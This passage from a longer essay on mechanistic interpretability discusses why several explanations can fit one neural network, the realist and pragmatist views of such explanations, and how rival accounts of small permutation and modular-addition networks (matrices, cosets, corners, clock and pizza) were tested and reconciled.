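| Mismatch of measure and claim | Researchers measure one thing and claim another | Claiming that a network computes whatever a probe can predict | Compare with random networks, or claim less |

The best remedy for non-identifiability depends on its cause. If the permitted explanations are so flexible that many of them fit anything, researchers should restrict them. This suits powerful probes, as well as the maps that Sutter and colleagues studied, since their tests already used interventions. But allowing only linear maps, for example, reduces the number of rivals at the risk of a misspecified explanation.

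Restricting the explanations helps less if the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose two units, A and B, both copy the same true-or-false input, and the network outputs "true" if either unit is on. If units outside the circuit are ablated to zero, a circuit with only A reproduces the network's outputs perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B or with both. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units, but it leaves a tie between A and B because they have the same role in the network.

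A researcher can settle the question by turning on one unit at a time while the input is false. Turning A on makes the network output "true", but the circuit with only B predicts "false" because A has no effect in it. Turning B on rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units remains, and a researcher who preferred small circuits would have rejected it.

If at least one permitted explanation fits perfectly, testing more interventions can reduce the number that do, but not increase it. In a real network, it is hard to know which interventions to try, because a backup mechanism may become active only in certain circumstances. If several explanations still fit, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them. In this example, a researcher who had only ablated units should report that either A or B is enough.

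### One algorithm or a useful model?

People disagree about how much it matters if several explanations fit the same network. Realists think a network runs a particular algorithm and the aim is to discover it. Pragmatists treat an explanation as a model for predicting and controlling the network, so several can be good at once. Méloux and colleagues find that researchers usually write as if there were only one answer, for example when they describe "discovering the circuit" for a task.

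A pragmatist can point out that thousands of explanations of a tiny XOR network meet the usual standards, so it is unclear what would make one of them the network's algorithm. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

A realist can reply that the standards are too weak. Unlike someone trying to find out whether the universe is at rest, researchers can add more interventions. In the example with units A and B, one more kind of intervention was enough to find the right circuit. Méloux and colleagues describe a stricter standard that a realist might adopt, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's activity and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

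This reply works well for claims about which parts of a network matter, but less well for claims about its algorithm. An algorithm is a simplified description, and there may be several accurate ways to simplify the same computation. The complete list of a network's steps is unique, but it isn't the short explanation the realist hoped to find.

The two views led to different verdicts in a dispute about interventions on combinations of activations. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that such an intervention can switch on a dormant pathway, which normally has no influence on the output. The output then changes as predicted, but the explanation misrepresents how the network usually works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each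 side states what it wants from an explanation.

Realists can object that usefulness is too easy a standard, because an explanation may work for a while and then fail. For example, someone who wanted to stop the network with units A and B from ever answering "true" might rely on the circuit with only A, remove A, and find that the network still answered "true". Pragmatists can accept this example, because control is one of the things they care about and the explanation failed at it. The maps that failed on new names were also bad by a pragmatic standard.

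*The Dead Salmons* takes the pragmatic side but asks for the same evidence a realist would need. It proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation must answer, what form it can take and how they measure its errors. People with different purposes can make these choices differently, but once they have chosen, how well each explanation does is a fact about the network, not a matter of taste. Realists also need to know whether the evidence singles out one explanation, because otherwise they can't claim to have found the true algorithm.

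If two explanations agree about every intervention anyone could make, a realist faces the same choice as with empirically equivalent theories in physics. She must either find another reason to believe one of them, such as simplicity, or conclude that they are the same explanation in different words, as with the XOR formulas that differ only in what they call true and false.

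## How were disputes over small arithmetic networks decided?

In 2023 and 2024, three research teams published different explanations of the same kind of small network. The teams could read every weight and try every possible input, and mathematicians already understood the task completely. Even so, the first two explanations seemed incompatible until the third team worked out how they were related.

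### Combining permutations

A permutation rearranges objects in a row, and five objects have 120 permutations. The network gets two of them, a and b, and must find the single permutation, written ab, that has the same effect as b followed by a. Suppose b swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and a reverses the row. The row ABCDE becomes BACDE and then EDCAB. Applying a first would give DECBA, so the order matters. The permutations form a group, which roughly means that combining any two gives a member of the set and that each can be undone.

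The network has one layer of 128 hidden units. Each unit has a learned number for every possible a and another for every possible b. It adds the two numbers for its inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network scores each of the 120 possible answers by taking a weighted sum of the units' outputs plus a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers typically train it on about 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs, and it learns to get nearly all the others right.

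### Multiplying matrices or detecting cosets

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that the network multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. A representation of a group assigns each member a matrix, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For example, hours on a clock can be represented by rotations. Turning by 90 degrees (3 hours) and then by 120 degrees (4 hours) is the same as turning by 210 degrees (7 hours).

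On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer c. One representation of the 120 permutations uses 4×4 matrices. The score for c is then the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, minus 1, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer one swap away scores 2. A simpler representation assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number.

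Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except multiplication of the +1s and −1s. They argue that hidden units detect cosets. A coset here is a set such as the 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1. In their example, a unit detects this coset with the following numbers.

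| Place k | Number for b, if b moves the object in place 5 to place k | Number for a, if a moves the object in place k to place 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If b moves the object to place 4 and a moves it from there to place 1, the numbers are 2 and −2, and the unit stays off. If a instead moves the object in place 2 to place 1, the numbers are 2 and 2, and the unit turns on, which shows that ab is not in the coset. Some mismatches give a negative sum, which the unit turns into zero, so the network needs a partner unit with the signs reversed. With units for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places, the network can find the answer by elimination.

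The output scores can't settle the dispute because both explanations predict the same pattern. The number of these cosets that contain both ab and c equals the number of objects that ab and c move to the same place, and the matrix score is that number minus 1.

### What each team checked

| Where to look | Prediction if the network multiplies matrices | Prediction if it detects cosets | Finding |
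|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores | Higher for answers that agree with ab in more places | The same | Both teams found this |
| A unit's input numbers | Combinations of the entries of one representation's matrices | One value for each coset | Both are true |
| A unit's output | Includes entries of the matrix for ab | Zero if ab is in the coset | Disputed |
| Replacing each unit's negative sums with positive ones | None | Lower loss | Loss fell |

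Chughtai and colleagues tested their explanation by removing parts of the hidden units' outputs. The part that matched the larger matrix for ab made up only about 11 percent of the variation in the units that used that representation, but removing it raised the network's loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 it would get by guessing. Removing the parts that matched the separate matrices for a and b made no difference.

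Stander and colleagues found that more than 99 percent of the hidden units in 228 networks were at least partly organised by cosets. When they removed the rest, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects. To test the coset explanation, they also changed the networks in ways such as swapping the numbers for a and b or reversing their signs. Every result was as they had predicted.

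Those results were much weaker evidence than they seemed. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no useful cosets, so the networks cannot be detecting them.

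| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make negative sums positive | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention lowered the loss in both groups. Stander and colleagues had called this a very strange property that matrix multiplication does not predict. Wu and colleagues have a simpler explanation. A hidden unit's output is half of its sum plus half of the sum's absolute value. The half-sums cancel across the network, so making negative sums positive doubles all the scores. This makes a network that is already right more confident, which lowers the loss. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the networks' passing them did little to support it, because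 networks that work differently pass them too.

### The structure both teams had missed

Wu and colleagues found that the units' numbers come from a geometric figure. For permutations of four objects, the figure is a tetrahedron, and each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges its corners. For five objects, the figure is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

Each hidden unit uses two corners, P and Q, which may be the same. It takes the corner that a moves to P and the corner that b moves Q to, and subtracts the height of the second from the height of the first, where height means position along some fixed direction. If the two corners it takes are the same, the difference is zero and ab moves Q to P. The numbers in the example above would be heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

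Both earlier teams had therefore described individual units correctly. The heights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and each corner has one height, so the unit's numbers are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that any unit with both properties gets its input numbers from a figure of this kind. They also found that all the units using the same figure measure height in the same direction, and that each of the 25 pairs of corners has a unit or a group of units, with the same total strength for every pair.

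In such a set of units, each possible answer corresponds to a rearrangement of the corners, and the right answer leaves them all in place. An answer's score falls by the total distance that its rearrangement moves corners upward. With the heights above, swapping two neighbouring corners lowers the score by 2, the smallest drop for any wrong answer. For every a and b, the network produces the same 120 scores but assigns them to different answers, so the right answer always leads by the same margin.

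### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues used Gross and colleagues' method of turning an explanation into a proof that the network is accurate. A program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. In the corner explanation this lead is always the same, so the program only has to run the ideal network on one pair of permutations. For every pair, the program then calculates how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the ideal one. If the lead is 10 and the real network could lose at most 7, it must be right on that pair. If it could lose 12, the program counts the pair as wrong.

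They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and obtained these results.

| Method | Average time | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every pair | 2.20 seconds | 100% |
| Corner explanation, all 100 networks | 0.75 seconds | 50.4% |
| Corner explanation, only the 55 networks that fit it | – | 91.7% |
| Coset explanation | – | 0% |

The average guarantee of 50.4 percent is misleading because most networks got one near 100 percent or near zero, with 45 getting at least 95 percent. The times exclude finding the corners and directions in each network, so the whole process isn't three times as fast as trying every pair. But the saving should grow with the size of the group. With 720 permutations of six objects and the same number of hidden units, trying every pair would take about 216 times as long, and the shorter check about 36 times as long.

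The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network. It implied that the right answer has some lead, but the real networks could differ from the ideal ones by much more than that lead. Wu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the explanation. Many choices of numbers cancel when ab is in a coset, and some of them also nearly cancel when it isn't. A unit's output weights are supposed to be lower for answers in the coset, but the explanation doesn't specify how much lower. It also omits the constant that the network adds to each answer's score. Removing this constant from the networks didn't help.

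The matrix explanation has a different gap, since it doesn't show how units that can only add numbers and replace negative sums with zero can multiply matrices. Wu and colleagues report no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation, but the only program they describe for that work is the one for cosets.

### The networks without a guarantee

Inspecting the weights showed that 45 networks did not fit the corner explanation. (The 45 that got strong guarantees are different networks.) In some of them, the units measured height in different directions. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests training had settled on a poor solution. In others, some pairs of corners had no unit. Wu and colleagues suspect such networks only approximate the full sum over pairs, but they don't claim to understand them.

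The explanation fits other groups less well. It failed for 48 percent of networks trained on permutations of four objects and for 78 percent of those trained on the 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps. But all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties the earlier teams had found in individual units, so the earlier descriptions apply to more networks, although they explain less about each one.

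A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof also depends on how someone chose to calculate the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. As with Duhem's failed predictions, the fault may lie in the explanation or in the other assumptions. Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic in the program for cosets, and a defender of that explanation could try to write a better program. A true explanation can also produce a weak proof, since about ten networks fitted the corner explanation but got guarantees below 95 percent.

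Failed proofs were still useful for finding mistakes. The interventions had given Stander and colleagues no reason to doubt their explanation, whereas Wu and colleagues tried and failed to prove that some networks were accurate, and so discovered that they didn't understand them. A strong guarantee is also harder to get by luck than a passed intervention, because the program doesn't assume the explanation is correct. The guarantee would still be true if someone gave the program the wrong corners, though it might be useless.

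### Was the better explanation also simpler?

The corner explanation takes longer to state than "the network multiplies matrices", but it leaves far fewer numbers to measure. Suppose 25 units use the representation with four rows and four columns. If we know only that each unit uses combinations of the 16 matrix entries, we need 16 numbers for its a inputs, 16 for its b inputs and 16 for its output weights, or 1,200 for all 25 units. With the corner explanation, we need four numbers for the shared direction and its scale, a fifth for the strength of the output, and a label for each unit to record which corners it uses.

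By this measure, which resembles description length, the corner explanation was both simpler and better fitting for the networks that followed it. This was because it made more specific claims, but those claims were false for nearly half the networks. Counting the words in each explanation would have favoured one of the earlier ones.

The figures also provided a measure of simplicity that matched what networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but their networks learned one four-by-four representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest figure for the common one has five corners, and the smallest for the rarer one has ten, so a complete set of units needs 25 for the first and 100 for the second. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest figure also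 ranks them by how often networks learned them. The frequencies were already known, but Wu and colleagues introduced the figures to describe weights, so this agreement is a prediction in Dellsén's sense.

### The clock and the pizza

In another case, rival explanations were easier to tell apart because they predicted different measurements. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. Many of the networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that adds the two numbers' angles, a method now called the clock. The method requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which a network can do with attention.

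Zhong and colleagues found that networks with attention switched off often use another method, which they call the pizza. The network computes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 3 + 3, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 all add to 6, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network uses absolute values instead of multiplication to find which line, or "slice", the midpoint is on.

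The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method doesn't. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The right answer's score therefore depends on how far apart the inputs are.

| Sum | Score of the right answer, clock | Score of the right answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
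| 0 + 6 | 1 | 0 |

A network can make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. One pizza network got 33 percent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91 percent with three.

Networks of both kinds answered every sum correctly, so accuracy on new sums could not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues instead measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of numbers with the same difference, compared with its variation across all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference determines the score, as in the pizza algorithm, and a value near 1 means that the difference hardly affects it. The value was 0.17 for a network without attention and 0.85 for an ordinary one.

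They also tested how slightly moving one input affects the scores. Because the pizza uses only the midpoint, moving either input has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. The similarity between the two inputs' effects, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 for the network without attention and 0.33 for the ordinary one.

Comparing the methods directly also prevented a mistake. With one circle isolated, the clock formula explained about 75 percent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, while the pizza formula explained 99 percent. Without a rival for comparison, the clock formula might have looked like a decent fit.

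The pizza and the clock methods each describe different networks, so neither explains them all. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some networks may use both methods at once on different circles. Many others fit neither explanation. Only about 34 percent of trained one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent for networks with two to four layers.

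### Attempts at a common account

The clock is a special case of the matrix explanation, since adding angles means multiplying rotation matrices. The pizza is linked to the corner explanation because in both, the outputs of hidden units add up to a simple score. Wu and colleagues describe work by Chun Hei Yip and others on modular addition networks in which many hidden units read the same circle from slightly different angles. Their outputs add up to almost exactly the pizza's score, including its dependence on the distance between the inputs. The units for permutations use pairs of corners instead of angles. The explanations therefore look like variations on one method, although nobody has shown that a single account covers all the networks, including those without circles or with missing pairs.

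Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analyses how networks learn these tasks during training. Early on, the output weights fit the data using hidden units that are still nearly random. Each hidden unit then improves independently until it reaches one of several local optima. Tian proves that for group tasks every such optimum uses a single representation, or a matched pair, so for addition modulo an odd number each unit uses one circle. The proof covers units that square their input, which the disputed networks do not use. If it extends to the units in those networks, it would explain why all the teams found units that specialise in this way, but not how the units work together.

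### How far this extends to language models

The methods that settled these disputes have only partly carried over to large language models. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with six to eight billion parameters represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. They proposed that these models add with a version of the clock algorithm. They supported this with interventions and with how well the helix fits the models' activations, but gave no proof of accuracy. The permutation networks show that an explanation can pass many intervention tests and still be incomplete.

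A proof about a language model would be much harder, because the worst-case errors that troubled Gross and colleagues would build up over its many layers. For the permutation networks, Stander and colleagues could compare each hidden unit with all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects because mathematicians had already listed them, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a network might complete a sentence.
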